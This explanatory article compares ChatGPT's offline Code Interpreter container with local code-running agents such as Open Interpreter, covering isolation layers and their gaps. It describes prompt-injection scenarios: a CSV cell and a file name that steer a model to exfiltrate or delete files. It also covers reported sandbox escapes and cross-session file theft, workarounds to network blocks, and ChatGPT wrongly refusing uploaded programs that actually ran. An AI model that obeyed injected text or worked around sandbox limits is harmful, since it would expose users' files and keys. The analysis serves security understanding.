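# ChatGPT's code sandbox and local code-running agents such as Open Interpreter

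## How a language model comes to run code

Code Interpreter is a ChatGPT feature that lets the chatbot's language model write short programs and use their results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened it to a small group of users in March 2023. The programs ran on OpenAI's servers, in an isolated environment with no internet connection. Within months, free tools such as Open Interpreter were running model-written code directly on the user's own computer, where it could access the user's files and network connection.

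OpenAI had built a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a running program can reach. Free tools such as Open Interpreter let people run code from the same models on their own computers, outside that boundary. What OpenAI's sandbox still prevented depends on where code runs in the steps between a user's request and the finished result.

### The model writes, another program runs

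A language model takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement that introduced Code Interpreter, that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". It added that this text can contain instructions, but another process has to follow them.

This has stayed true as models have improved. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), in *From model to agent*, describe a much more capable OpenAI system in which the model still only proposes a tool call. A tool call is output in an agreed format that names an operation and its inputs, such as "run this command". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the same rule in its developer guide *How tool use works*: "The model never runs anything on its own."

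Training has made the proposals more reliable. Xu and colleagues explain that OpenAI trains its models on examples of tools in use and their effects, so that they learn when to propose a call. Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs that use the exact formats of its standard tools. A program can also work without a special format by searching an ordinary reply for a block of code and running it, so a vendor that lets people read a model's code has little control over whether they run it. When OpenAI announced its plugins in March 2023, it noted that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas.

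Outside programs usually reach a vendor's model through an API, a paid interface that accepts text and returns the model's reply. OpenAI tells developers that when the reply contains a call to one of their own tools, their application must execute the call and send back the result. A local agent is a program of this kind that runs on the user's computer. It sends requests to a model and runs the returned code on the same computer.

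### One small task, message by message

Suppose a folder contains a spreadsheet file, orders.csv, whose "amount" column has four entries: 310.00, 95.50, 1,250.00 and 144.50. The user wants the average.

The agent program's first message to the model contains the user's question ("What is the average of the amount column in orders.csv?") and a description of the available tools. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, reproduces such a description from Codex CLI, OpenAI's local agent. The description gives the tool's name and the inputs it accepts, including the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Codex also adds a note on the current folder and the type of command line. At this stage the model has the file's name but none of its contents.

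The second message is the model's reply, a tool call containing a few lines of Python:

```python
import csv
rows = list(csv.DictReader(open("orders.csv")))
amounts = [float(r["amount"]) for r in rows]
print(sum(amounts) / len(amounts))
```

So far this is only text, and nothing has touched the file. The agent program now extracts the code, starts Python and captures whatever Python prints. Python stops at the third entry, because it cannot read a number with a comma in it. The agent program sends the error back as the third message, tagged with the identifier of the call it answers. In simplified form:

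```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "output": "ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,250.00'"
}
```

With the error in its input, the model produces a fourth message, a new call with one changed line:

```python
amounts = [float(r["amount"].replace(",", "")) for r in rows]
```

The agent program runs the new version and returns the result, 450.0, as the fifth message. The model then writes the sixth, an ordinary sentence giving the user the average as 450. The loop ends because this message contains no tool call.

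The word "agent" mostly refers to this cycle of writing, running and revising code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a developer guide to the API version of the feature, a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it works. The loop usually has a limit, though. The general algorithm in Pirch and colleagues' paper has a maximum number of steps. Anthropic caps the number of rounds on its own servers and, when a turn reaches the cap, returns it unfinished for the developer to resume.

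"Works" here means that the code ran. If the first script had skipped any entry it could not read, it would have printed 183.33, with no error to prompt the model to revise the code. The loop is good at repairing failures that show up in the output, but it gives much less protection against plausible wrong answers.

The output also matters for privacy. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, including earlier tool calls and their results. Anything the code prints is therefore sent to whoever runs the model. If the model's code had printed every row to find the bad entry, all of them would have gone to OpenAI's servers, even though Python was running on the user's laptop. Printed data stays on the laptop only if the model runs there too. Codex allows this, since users can point it at any model service that accepts the same type of request.

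The model gets information about the computer only through these messages. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a guide to the company's hosted sandbox, warns developers that when they give Claude both that sandbox and a command line of their own, Claude sometimes uses the wrong one or acts as if a file created in one existed in the other. Anthropic recommends explaining the difference in the written instructions. Such instructions can help a model choose sensibly, but only the software that executes a command, or the operating system beneath it, can stop the command from running.

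### Four questions behind "sandboxed or local"

People often describe the choice as one between a sandboxed tool and a local one. At least four separate questions sit inside that description:

1. Whose machine runs the code?
2. Which files can the code read, and which can it change?
3. Does it have outbound network access, meaning the ability to open connections to other computers?
4. Which passwords or keys can it use?

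ChatGPT's original setup was restrictive on all four questions. It ran code in a container, an isolated and disposable computing environment on a server. OpenAI describes the current API version as a fully sandboxed virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own memory and disk. It expires after 20 minutes without use, and OpenAI then discards the data inside. The early container combined all the restrictions, but later products show that a system can have some without the others.

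The machine that runs the code is the easiest part to vary. OpenAI's guide *Shell* describes two modes for a tool that lets models run commands. In one, OpenAI runs the commands in a container it manages, and in the other, the developer runs them on a machine they choose. A single setting in the request selects the mode, and both modes use the same message format for commands and results. The same command from a model could have very different consequences depending on the mode.

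Whether code can reach the network depends on how its environment is configured, not on whose computer it runs on. OpenAI's hosted containers have no network access by default, but a customer can allow connections to an allowlist, a list of approved addresses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex also runs with network access off by default on the user's own computer, where the operating system enforces the limits. The agent program still needs a connection to reach the model, but the commands it runs stay offline unless the user changes a setting. A hosted sandbox can therefore have network access while a local one has none. Access can also change during a task. In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run with full internet access, but the agent then runs without it by default.

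Reading and writing files need separate permissions. A hosted container holds the files the user uploads and those the code creates there. A local agent runs on a disk that already contains the user's other files, and any limit on its access to them has to come from a sandbox. OpenAI lets Codex users block the agent from reading particular files, such as those that store passwords, while still letting it edit the rest of a project.

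Passwords and keys are easy to overlook because they often sit in files or settings that any program on the machine can read. OpenAI warns developers that model-written code can read a key placed in its environment, and advises keeping credentials for other services outside that environment. In OpenAI's hosted shell, for example, the model and the container receive only a placeholder such as $API_KEY. A separate component inserts the real key into requests to approved addresses, so the code can use an account without having access to its key.

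| Arrangement | Machine | Files in reach | Outbound network access for the code | Passwords and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Interpreter in ChatGPT, March 2023 | OpenAI's | Uploads and files the code creates | None | Only any that the user uploads |
| OpenAI's hosted shell with an allowlist and placeholder keys | OpenAI's | Uploads and files the code creates or downloads | Listed addresses | Usable at approved addresses, but hidden from the code |
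| Codex on the user's computer, default settings | The user's | Typically the current project folder | None | Any in files that the sandbox leaves readable |
| Local agent without a sandbox | The user's | Everything the user's account can open | Whatever the user has | Any that the user's programs can read |

### Why the combination matters

The four settings are independent, but the harm they allow depends on how they combine. Suppose a cell in the amount column of orders.csv contains, instead of a number, a stranger's instruction to copy every file in the folder to a certain web address. Python fails on that cell, and its error message quotes the contents. The agent program then passes the error to the model, so the instruction becomes part of the model's input.

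A prompt injection is text in a file or web page that a model reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Code-running agents are vulnerable to this because requests and results reach the model in the same stream of text. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents that run in environments controlled by their users, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context. Rules against obeying such text offer limited protection because the model has to interpret those rules too, and later text can override them.

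The outcome depends on which setup in the table runs the code. In the 2023 container, the code could read only the files from that conversation and could not open a network connection. By default, Codex could read the project folder but could not send it anywhere by running a command. With an allowlist, the attacker would need to be able to receive data at an approved address, a risk OpenAI notes in its guide. A local agent with no sandbox could carry out the full instruction unless the user stopped it.

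AI boxing is an older proposal to keep a powerful AI safe by cutting it off from the world except for a narrow channel, such as a text conversation with a human overseer. An offline container somewhat resembles such a box, but boxing is meant for a system that might itself try to get out, while OpenAI wrote in 2023 of preventing unintended side effects from generated code. A model that can only emit text is in one sense boxed already, but boxing also depends on what happens to the text after it leaves the model. A local agent acts on that text, perhaps with nobody reading it first.

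The security of ChatGPT's container does not by itself determine how much harm the container prevented. A restriction is binding, with respect to a given harm, if removing it would make that harm more likely given the alternatives people have. Someone who wanted a model's code to run with internet access could soon use a local agent such as Open Interpreter, so the container could be close to irrelevant for them. It could still be binding for someone who uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and never installed anything else, because that person depended on OpenAI's settings.

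## What ChatGPT's offline container blocked, and whom it protected

OpenAI announced Code Interpreter on 23 March 2023, in the post that introduced ChatGPT plugins, tools the chatbot's model could call during a conversation. OpenAI described Code Interpreter as a working Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment" with some temporary disk space. The firewall, which filtered network connections, kept the code offline.

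The Python session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so new code could build on earlier code. For example, if the user asked for the average in orders.csv and then the median, the model could reuse the list of amounts already in memory. Users could upload files to the conversation's workspace and download the results. OpenAI suggested using the feature to solve mathematical problems, analyze and chart data, and convert files between formats.

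Early testing began in March with people from a waiting list. Latent Space's *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5*, an essay and podcast from July 2023, describes testers getting access in April, May and June. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began offering the feature on 6 July 2023 as an optional beta to everyone with ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription. Latent Space put that group at about two million people. By 28 August OpenAI was calling the feature Advanced Data Analysis.

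In 2023 ChatGPT users could upload files of up to 100 megabytes, and each run of Python code could last at most 120 seconds. Simon Willison told the Latent Space podcast that he had zipped a 150-megabyte data file to get it under the upload limit, and that the model then unzipped it and started work. By February 2024 the time limit was 60 seconds and internet access was still disabled, according to a copy of the model's instructions that the GitHub user BytefishMedium posted. When Open Interpreter's developers compared their local tool with OpenAI's service, they listed the original upload and time limits, along with the loss of files when a session ended.

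Losing files after a timeout caused problems because the conversation remained. One of the Latent Space hosts found that the model kept writing code for the missing files, since nothing in its input showed that they were gone.

Many subscribers could not check the code themselves. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had used the alpha for a couple of months, wrote in One Useful Thing's *What AI can do with a toolbox... Getting started with Code Interpreter* that the tool might be "most useful for those who do not code at all". Someone who cannot read Python is unlikely to spot a dangerous line before it runs, so these users relied on the container to limit damage that a programmer might have prevented by reading the code.

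### Why OpenAI blocked the network

OpenAI wrote that its main consideration in connecting a model to a programming language was sandboxing the code so that it would not have "unintended side-effects in the real world". It also capped the resources each session could use. OpenAI acknowledged that blocking network access made the sandbox less useful, but called the block "the right initial tradeoff". It later loosened the block for some of its products.

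Code in the container could not download a missing software package, fetch current data or use an online service. For example, a Latent Space host wanted to fill gaps in a table of superheroes with facts that the language model already had. The model tried to do this by writing code, but the code could not call OpenAI's own API to get the facts.

The block applied to the code, not to ChatGPT as a whole. In the same post, OpenAI announced a browsing plugin that could make only GET requests, which retrieve web pages, and could not take actions such as submitting forms. OpenAI also called plugins from other companies its "safety-first" method of connecting models to the outside world. Each of these connections allowed a restricted set of operations, whereas Python with an open connection could have sent almost any request to any address. OpenAI would then have had much less control over what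 the model could do online.

OpenAI ran model-written code in sandboxes before ChatGPT. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes how OpenAI researchers tested Codex, an early code-writing model (not the later agent of the same name), by running its programs and checking their answers. The researchers considered this a security risk because generated code is often wrong and the intent of public code is unknown. They designed the sandbox to prevent programs from changing the host computer or network, remaining there after a test, accessing sensitive resources or copying data out.

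*SandboxEval* (2025), a paper on testing such environments, adds that an attacker could manipulate a model into compromising the system it runs on.

### What each layer stops

Process isolation separates a program from others on the same server. On Linux, programs reach disks, memory and network connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux can put a group of programs in a container with a private view of the machine, so that they cannot see or interrupt programs in other containers. *From fork() to Fleet* (2026), by the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj, explains that ordinary containers have a weakness because all those on a server share the same kernel. Code that exploits a bug in that kernel could take over the server and expose another user's data.

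Stronger designs put another layer between the code and the shared kernel. gVisor, a tool for isolating containers, gives each sandbox a substitute kernel that handles most of the program's requests. An attacker would have to break out of the substitute and then get through the real kernel. OpenAI's researchers chose gVisor for their 2021 sandbox. A virtual machine goes further by running its own complete kernel, which the processor keeps separate from the host's. Bhardwaj recommends small virtual machines as a starting point for agents, but warns that code could escape from these too. OpenAI's 2023 announcement did not name the technology behind Code Interpreter, so we can't tell from the announcement alone how strong the isolation was.

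ChatGPT's container had its own file system, and code running there could open only the files in it. These were a Linux system, more than 330 preinstalled Python libraries (by Latent Space's count) and whatever the user had uploaded. A command to open the user's Documents folder would fail because that folder was on another computer. The separation did not protect the uploaded copy, which the code could change or delete.

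The network block stops code from sending uploaded data elsewhere, downloading more software, or contacting other people's computers. It has to work from outside the container, because a user who can run arbitrary code can change much of what is inside. For example, *Jailbreaking GPT-4′s code interpreter*, a LessWrong post based on about 20 hours of exploring the feature in May 2023, reports that OpenAI had removed a standard command for testing network connections. Other software in the container could attempt the same test, but none of the attempts in the post reached the internet.

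Willison thought in July 2023 that nobody was likely to find a way through the network block. But in March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported a hidden path by which uploaded data could leave the container. OpenAI had closed the path on 20 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

Time, memory and disk limits keep code from using too much of the machine. A time limit, for example, stops an infinite loop. Bhardwaj notes that without such limits, a program that keeps starting copies of itself can prevent other users' code from running, even if it never reads their files. The limits also keep down the vendor's costs.

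The container's resource limits were fairly loose in 2023. The LessWrong post describes writing more than 80 gigabytes of files within minutes, which was possible because the limits on time and writing applied to each Python process separately, and ChatGPT could run several in one reply. One commenter reported that the system showed about 55 gigabytes of memory, but another pointed out that this figure might not match what the server could supply. In *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, another user found 1 gigabyte. OpenAI now lets API customers choose between 1, 4, 16 and 64 gigabytes, and charges more for the larger sizes.

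### What users could still do inside

OpenAI gave users a lot of freedom within these limits. It told them in a text file in the container that it had allocated the system just for them, so "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system".

In April 2023, Willison got around the network block that stopped ChatGPT's container from downloading packages. As he explains in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*, a user could download packages on their own computer and upload them to ChatGPT, which then installed them for the rest of the session. He also uploaded Deno, a program that runs JavaScript, and got ChatGPT to write and run JavaScript code. The same approach worked for the programming language Lua.

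By July, Willison told the Latent Space podcast, OpenAI seemed to have stopped both the package uploads and the running of other programs. Willison could not see why, asking "what harm could I possibly do?" in a container with no network connection and limited time and disk space. According to a later note on Willison's page, ChatGPT often replied that it could not run uploaded programs, but they still seemed to work. At least part of the apparent restriction therefore came from the model's refusals rather than the container.

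The LessWrong post found the same gap on a larger scale. The model stated that it could read, write and delete files only in certain folders, but its code could do all three elsewhere in the container. The post presented this as evidence of weak security. Someone who claimed to have helped build the feature replied that neither Python nor the model was supposed to provide a security boundary. According to this person, some of the model's rules were meant to discourage it from messing up the machine, and some other limits kept users from accidentally breaking their own container. The person added that nothing inside the container was private and that OpenAI had further controls outside it that users could not see.

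Other commenters disagreed about whether this was careful design. One argued that planning for the inner rules to fail showed good security thinking. Another replied that, given how worried OpenAI said it was about AI, it should use every available barrier and be very sure of the outer one. The decision not to rely on the model's rules seems reasonable, since anyone who can run arbitrary code can get past them. But it leaves almost everything depending on the outer boundary, which is why the gap Check Point found in 2026 mattered.

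### Five things the container could protect

People who say that a container makes code execution "safe" may have quite different dangers in mind. A container like ChatGPT's can protect at least five things:

1. The vendor's servers and other customers. For example, code might escape from one user's container and read a spreadsheet that another user has uploaded.
2. The user's own files and keys. A faulty clean-up script might delete years of photographs, or malicious code might copy a saved password.
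3. Outsiders whom code might attack. A badly written loop might request pages from a small website so quickly that the site stops working.
4. The world from a model acting against instructions. A user might ask for a chart and nothing else, and the model might write code that also publishes the data online.
5. The world from a user with bad intent. Someone might ask for a program that tries stolen passwords on a bank's login page.

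The same network block would protect outsiders from a bug, a model that ignores its instructions or a malicious user. These causes are still worth separating, because only the malicious user has a reason to look for another way to run the code.

OpenAI said the sandbox was meant to avoid unintended side effects in the real world. That reason best fits accidental harm to outsiders. It could also apply to a model that does something the user did not ask for, but it does not naturally apply to a user who intends the harm.

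Elsewhere in the same announcement, in a general passage about plugins, OpenAI warned of bad actors who would "defraud, mislead, or abuse others", and separately of "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model". It said that these concerns had shaped the plugin platform from the start. Code Interpreter was one of the plugins, but OpenAI did not give either danger as its specific reason for taking the container offline. The self-described developer on LessWrong said more directly that the lack of internet access was meant to prevent users from "doing bad things to other people". That is useful evidence about the design, but it comes from a forum comment, not an official statement.

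The sandbox very likely protected OpenAI's own servers and other customers, but this is an inference, since OpenAI did not mention them in its announcement. Resource limits make sense on shared machines, and in 2021 OpenAI's researchers had listed protecting the host and network among their goals. In a 2026 talk, Bhardwaj said that a sandbox for a product has to protect both the infrastructure and user data.

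eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes research in which containers belonging to different accounts, which were supposed to be isolated, could exchange information through an internal service that both could reach. Separating the containers' programs and files did not prevent this. OpenAI has since shut down the service.

We also infer that the user's own files and keys were protected, mostly because the code ran on OpenAI's servers. Code there had no route to the user's laptop, so OpenAI did not have to block access to it. Files that the user uploaded were less secure. The network block made it harder for code to pass them to a third party, but OpenAI had a copy.

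The container also did not fully separate one user's conversations from each other. The LessWrong post describes saving a file in one conversation and opening it in another. The self-described developer explained that OpenAI provided no more than one sandbox per user, so simultaneous sessions could share a disk. This became a bigger problem in November 2023, when OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build for others. *ChatGPT: Lack of Isolation between Code Interpreter sessions of GPTs*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, found that a malicious GPT could steal or overwrite files from the same user's conversations with other GPTs. The boundary between customers did not prevent this because the malicious instructions ran inside the victim's own container.

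### A script that deletes and a script that scans

A user might ask ChatGPT to tidy up some uploaded files and get a script that mistakenly deletes every file it can reach. In the container, the script could destroy the uploaded copy of orders.csv, any results the user had not yet downloaded and perhaps enough of the system to stop Python from working. It might also delete files from another of the user's conversations if the two conversations shared a disk. The original orders.csv would still be on the user's laptop, and other customers would lose nothing unless the code escaped from the container. In most cases the user could start a new session and upload the file again.

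The separate file system limits the damage in much the same way whether the deletion came from a prompt injection, a model ignoring its instructions or the user's own request. The network block adds very little here unless the script has a key to files stored online, because a hosted container with full internet access would protect the files on the laptop just as well.

Now suppose the script scans the internet, trying to connect to one address after another and recording which computers answer and what services they offer. Security researchers do this for legitimate reasons, but attackers also do it to find machines they can break into. A separate file system does not prevent the scan, because the scan doesn't use any of the user's files. Process isolation does not prevent it either, because programs ordinarily make network connections.

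Time limits alone would make it impractical to scan the whole internet from a chat window. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses. At 1,000 addresses a second, a 120-second run would cover 120,000 of them, so a full scan would take about 36,000 runs. But 120 seconds is plenty for scanning one company's network, which only the network block prevents.

The block protects outsiders whether the scan results from a mistake, a model acting on its own or a user looking for a target. It also protects OpenAI, since code could scan the computers next to its own container instead of the public internet. OpenAI's 2021 sandbox had firewall rules for this purpose, which blocked inbound and outbound connections except those the researchers needed to control their experiments.

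But the container could only stop the scan from running on OpenAI's servers. The model's training and instructions determined whether it would write the script. A user who had the script could copy it and run it at home, and a local agent does that copying automatically. At the July 2023 release, a participant in the Latent Space podcast suggested asking ChatGPT to print each command that needed the internet, so that a person could run it and paste back the result. Willison replied that ChatGPT sometimes did something similar without prompting, by telling the user to copy a command into their own terminal.

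## How Open Interpreter ran code on the user's machine

A software directory lists 14 July 2023 as the release date of Open Interpreter's source code, eight days after OpenAI began offering Code Interpreter to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. An early release note describes Open Interpreter as a "minimal, open-source implementation of OpenAI's Code Interpreter".

In *Show HN*, a 30 August post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Killian Lucas (2023) described building Open Interpreter over the summer and promised no limits on file size, run time or web access.

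Latent Space reported in July that open-source attempts to copy Code Interpreter after OpenAI's March demonstration had "mostly flopped", and attributed this to the quality of OpenAI's model. Anyone can run Python on a laptop, but it was harder to get a model that could write a program, correct it and continue through several steps. Open Interpreter did not need its own model because users could connect it to GPT-4 with their own OpenAI API key. Its main attraction was that it avoided OpenAI's sandbox, but OpenAI still sold these users access to the model.

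### What Open Interpreter offered over the container

Open Interpreter's developers called OpenAI's service "hosted, closed-source, and heavily restricted" in their README, the introductory page that comes with a program's source code. They objected to the lack of internet access, the limited set of preinstalled packages, the upload and time limits, and the loss of files when a session ended. Running the code locally removed all of these restrictions without any technical advance, because an ordinary program on a laptop has none of them.

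Open Interpreter could work on a user's files without an upload. This may be its most useful difference from ChatGPT, though the developers left it off their list. One example request in the README is "Add subtitles to all videos in /videos." To do the same in ChatGPT, a user would have had to upload the videos, keep each upload under the limit and download the results.

The README somewhat overstated this freedom. A laptop has its own limits on memory and disk space, and users paid OpenAI for GPT-4's input and output. Version 0.1.5 of Open Interpreter added an option to cap spending per session, and the release notes used ten cents as an example. The README's comparison with ChatGPT also became outdated. A 2024 version still listed the 120-second limit, although the copy of ChatGPT's instructions posted that February gave 60 seconds.

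### From a function call to a running program

Open Interpreter gives the model a function called exec(), which takes the name of a programming language and the code to run. Calling a function here is the same as making a tool call, as in the orders.csv example. To list the files on the desktop, the model might pass "shell" as the language and `ls ~/Desktop` as the code.

Open Interpreter displays the code in the terminal, the window where users type commands, and asks the user to approve it. If the user agrees, the program passes the code to the software that runs that language, shows the output, and continues the usual loop.

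This one function, exec(), covers a wide range of actions because it accepts any code the model writes. At launch it ran Python, shell commands, JavaScript and HTML. It also supported AppleScript, which can control applications on a Mac.

Some models could not produce function calls in the required format, so Open Interpreter told them to put the code in a marked block in an ordinary reply, then extracted the block and ran it. Almost any model that could write code could therefore control the computer, even if its maker had not intended it to.

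The operating system sets a program's permissions largely according to which user account started it. Code run by Open Interpreter runs "with user-level privileges" and no default sandbox, according to *Open Interpreter Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI. It could therefore open the user's photographs, tax returns and saved keys, change or delete most of them, and connect to other computers, including those on the same home or office network. It ordinarily could not read another account's private files or alter protected parts of the system without an administrator's password.

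Later versions gave the model easier ways to use these privileges. According to Open Interpreter's *Releases*, version 0.2.0, from around the start of 2024, added functions for taking screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The next update added functions for the Mac's calendar, contacts, mail and text messages. In one example, the code looks up a contact, then sends that person a text message and an email with an attachment. The code doesn't need a password because the user has already signed in to the mail application. ChatGPT's container had no signed-in applications for code to use.

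### Running without a vendor

When Open Interpreter used GPT-4, OpenAI still had some control. It received the requests and the output of the code, its model could refuse a task, and it could close a customer's account. Users could remove OpenAI from the process by running a model on their own computer.

In September 2023, Lucas told a commenter on Open Interpreter's Product Hunt page that the command `interpreter --local` would install and run Code Llama, a code-writing model from Meta. He called this option "private and free". Version 0.1.8 switched to Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Open Interpreter's *Running Locally* describes a later menu that let users choose among several programs for running models, including Ollama and LM Studio. In this setup, no vendor could see the conversation or withdraw a model the user had already downloaded.

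The early local models were a poor substitute for GPT-4. By default, local mode limited the model's input to 3,000 tokens (word fragments) and its replies to 1,000. A long list of files could take up much of that space. Open Interpreter's developers wrote that GPT-4 would outperform local models, and advised users to give the local models extra guidance.

The program also has a setting called `offline`, which turns off Open Interpreter's own online features, such as Open Procedures, a service that supplied the model with instructions for particular tasks. The setting does not block network access for the code that Open Interpreter runs. A model running entirely on a laptop could still write a program that uploaded the user's files, and Open Interpreter could run it.

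### Finding the largest files on a desktop

On 24 November 2024, Simon Willison asked Open Interpreter to "find largest files on my desktop". The program, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, displayed Python code and prompted him to confirm before running it. After he agreed, the code found a 4.06-gigabyte screen recording, a 1.18-gigabyte podcast video and three smaller recordings. One of the five was in a desktop folder, so the code had searched subfolders too.

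A script for this job can be very short. The following is an illustration, not the code that GPT-4o wrote:

```python
from pathlib import Path

desktop = Path.home() / "Desktop"
files = [p for p in desktop.rglob("*") if p.is_file()]
files.sort(key=lambda p: p.stat().st_size, reverse=True)
for p in files[:5]:
    print(p, p.stat().st_size)
```

`Path.home()` returns the home folder of the account running the code. On Willison's computer, that folder contained his desktop. In ChatGPT's container, the same call would return a folder on OpenAI's server, and the script would find none of his files.

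Uploading files to ChatGPT would not have helped much. Willison would have had to upload everything on the desktop to learn which files were largest, and all five of the files he found, the smallest about 290 megabytes, were over ChatGPT's 2023 upload limit.

During the local search, the videos stayed on the computer, but Open Interpreter sent their file names to OpenAI in the output, including one that contained a person's name.

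If the last line of the script were `p.unlink()` instead, the script would delete the five largest files without moving them to the Trash. The operating system would allow this because Open Interpreter ran every script with the privileges of Willison's account, which had permission to delete those files. The model might write that line because it misunderstood a request to free up space, or because it followed a prompt injection, perhaps one hidden in the name of a downloaded file.

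### What the safeguards would catch

Open Interpreter's developers said that running model-written code on one's own computer was "inherently risky" and did not guarantee that their safeguards would work. The deletion script is a useful test of each safeguard.

By default, Open Interpreter ran no code until the user approved it. This would stop the deletion if the user read the last line and knew that `unlink` deletes a file. But Lucas wrote on Product Hunt that the project had "a strong focus on non-programmers". Those users would often be unable to spot the problem, even if they kept reading the prompts carefully. Programmers could miss things too, because the prompt showed only the code the model had written. If that code downloaded and started another program, the user would see the download address but not what the program did.

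Users could turn off confirmation with the `-y` option. The README advised users who did this to watch the program "like a self-driving car" and be ready to close the terminal. Closing the terminal might interrupt a long upload, but a script can delete files before anyone can react. The README also showed how to tell the model to add `-y` to its shell commands, so that other programs, such as package installers, would not ask for confirmation either.

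Open Interpreter's developers described the model's alignment, the training that shapes its behaviour, as one of the primary safety mechanisms. For example, they said GPT-4 would refuse to run `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on the disk. Such refusals could help with obviously destructive requests. The deletion script is much less obviously destructive, because people often want to delete large videos, and the model may lack the information that one of them is the only copy.

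Refusals also depend on the model recognising the danger, so they offer little protection against its own mistakes. Open Interpreter's *Best Practices* warns that models "can be tricked into doing things that they shouldn't", which would include following a prompt injection. The developers thought this safeguard was even weaker for local models such as Mistral, which they described as having "little or no alignment". Someone who ran a local model to keep data away from OpenAI could therefore lose much of this protection.

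Open Interpreter's experimental safe mode scanned code with Semgrep, a tool that looks for known dangerous patterns without running the code. It was off by default and required users to install extra software. Open Interpreter's *Safe Mode* explains that the feature could scan each piece of code automatically or ask first, and that turning it on also prevented code from running without confirmation.

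Semgrep could catch some common security mistakes, such as passing a stranger's text directly to the shell. It would have much more trouble with the deletion script, because many legitimate programs delete files the same way and the code doesn't show whether the user wanted that. Willison was not convinced by this approach either. He thought running the code in a sandbox would be much more robust, though he noted that sandboxing Python is still very difficult.

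The developers also recommended guarddog, a tool that checks software packages for malicious code. Safe mode did not run it automatically, but users could add an instruction, in capital letters, telling the model to scan every package before installing it. If the model did not follow the instruction, or followed a prompt injection, it could install a package without scanning it.

Docker is widely used software for running containers, and it works on a user's own computer. Open Interpreter's support for it was experimental. Open Interpreter's developers published a procedure in which the user writes a short configuration file, builds a container from it and starts Open Interpreter inside. This would keep the deletion script from reaching the user's desktop, but it would also prevent the original search from working there.

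To make the search work, the user would have to mount the desktop, which makes the folder available inside the container. The commands in the guide mount folders with write access, so the deletion script would again remove the original files. Docker can also mount a folder as read-only, which would allow the search and block the deletion, but the guide does not include this option.

Network access was a bigger gap. The guide puts the user's OpenAI key in the container's settings, where model-written code can read it, and starts the container without a network block. Open Interpreter ran entirely inside the container and needed a connection to reach GPT-4, so the code had that connection too. It could have sent the key, or any file in a mounted folder, to a stranger. Open Interpreter's developers wrote that Docker "completely isolates it from your system", which was too strong a claim for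 a container with the user's files mounted in it.

Open Interpreter also offered a connection to E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents. With this option, Python code ran in E2B's cloud, but shell commands and JavaScript still ran on the user's computer. In the desktop search, the Python script would find nothing in the cloud sandbox. The model might then reasonably try a shell command, which would run outside the sandbox with access to the real desktop.

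For users who had switched off confirmation, the README suggested Google Colab or Replit, which run code on a company's servers. A later version also recommended GitHub Codespaces, another hosted service, where users could approve commands "without worrying about damaging the system". Like ChatGPT's container, these services would protect the files on a laptop from the deletion script, but users had to give up direct access to their own files, the main advantage of running Open Interpreter locally.

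### How other tools isolated code

AutoGPT, an experimental program that used GPT-4 to pursue a goal over many steps, did more to isolate Python code. OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), a July entry in a database of software flaws, reports that AutoGPT ran custom Python code in a temporary Docker container, even when the user ran AutoGPT directly on the computer. The container was supposed to have no access to files outside a workspace folder. In a copy of the source code, Hugging Face's *Execute code in a Docker container*, the program also checks that a file is in the workspace before running it.

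Other developers copied Code Interpreter more directly. The GitHub user MrGreyfun created Local Code Interpreter on 18 August 2023, according to *local-code-interpreter*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software. Like Open Interpreter, it ran code on the user's device. Another project, Code Interpreter API, was first released on 5 August, according to Ecosyste.ms. PyPI's *gpt-code-interpreter*, the project's download page, describes a sandbox called CodeBox, in which code could use the internet and install packages. A sandbox like this could lift two of the restrictions that Open Interpreter's developers complained about, without exposing the rest of the user's disk.

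In January 2024, Microsoft made Docker the default for running code in AutoGen, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Code execution in docker* (2024) explains that developers could still run code directly on their computers by changing a setting for one agent or all of them. Open Interpreter had the opposite default, so users who wanted Docker had to set it up themselves. It still ran code directly on the computer when Willison tried it in November 2024. But Real Python describes today's Open Interpreter as a new program, based on OpenAI's Codex, with built-in sandboxing.

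## Did free local tools make the container irrelevant?

If GPT-4's code could so easily run online on a laptop, perhaps ChatGPT's offline container no longer prevented anything.

People were making a version of this argument before Open Interpreter existed. On 24 March 2023, the day after OpenAI announced its plugins, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad, 2023) pointed out an apparent contradiction. OpenAI had kept ChatGPT's code interpreter offline for safety reasons but had also partnered with Zapier, a service that connects online applications, to let ChatGPT perform "over 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps". Someone replied, "What's something that this enables that wasn't already possible with the API?"

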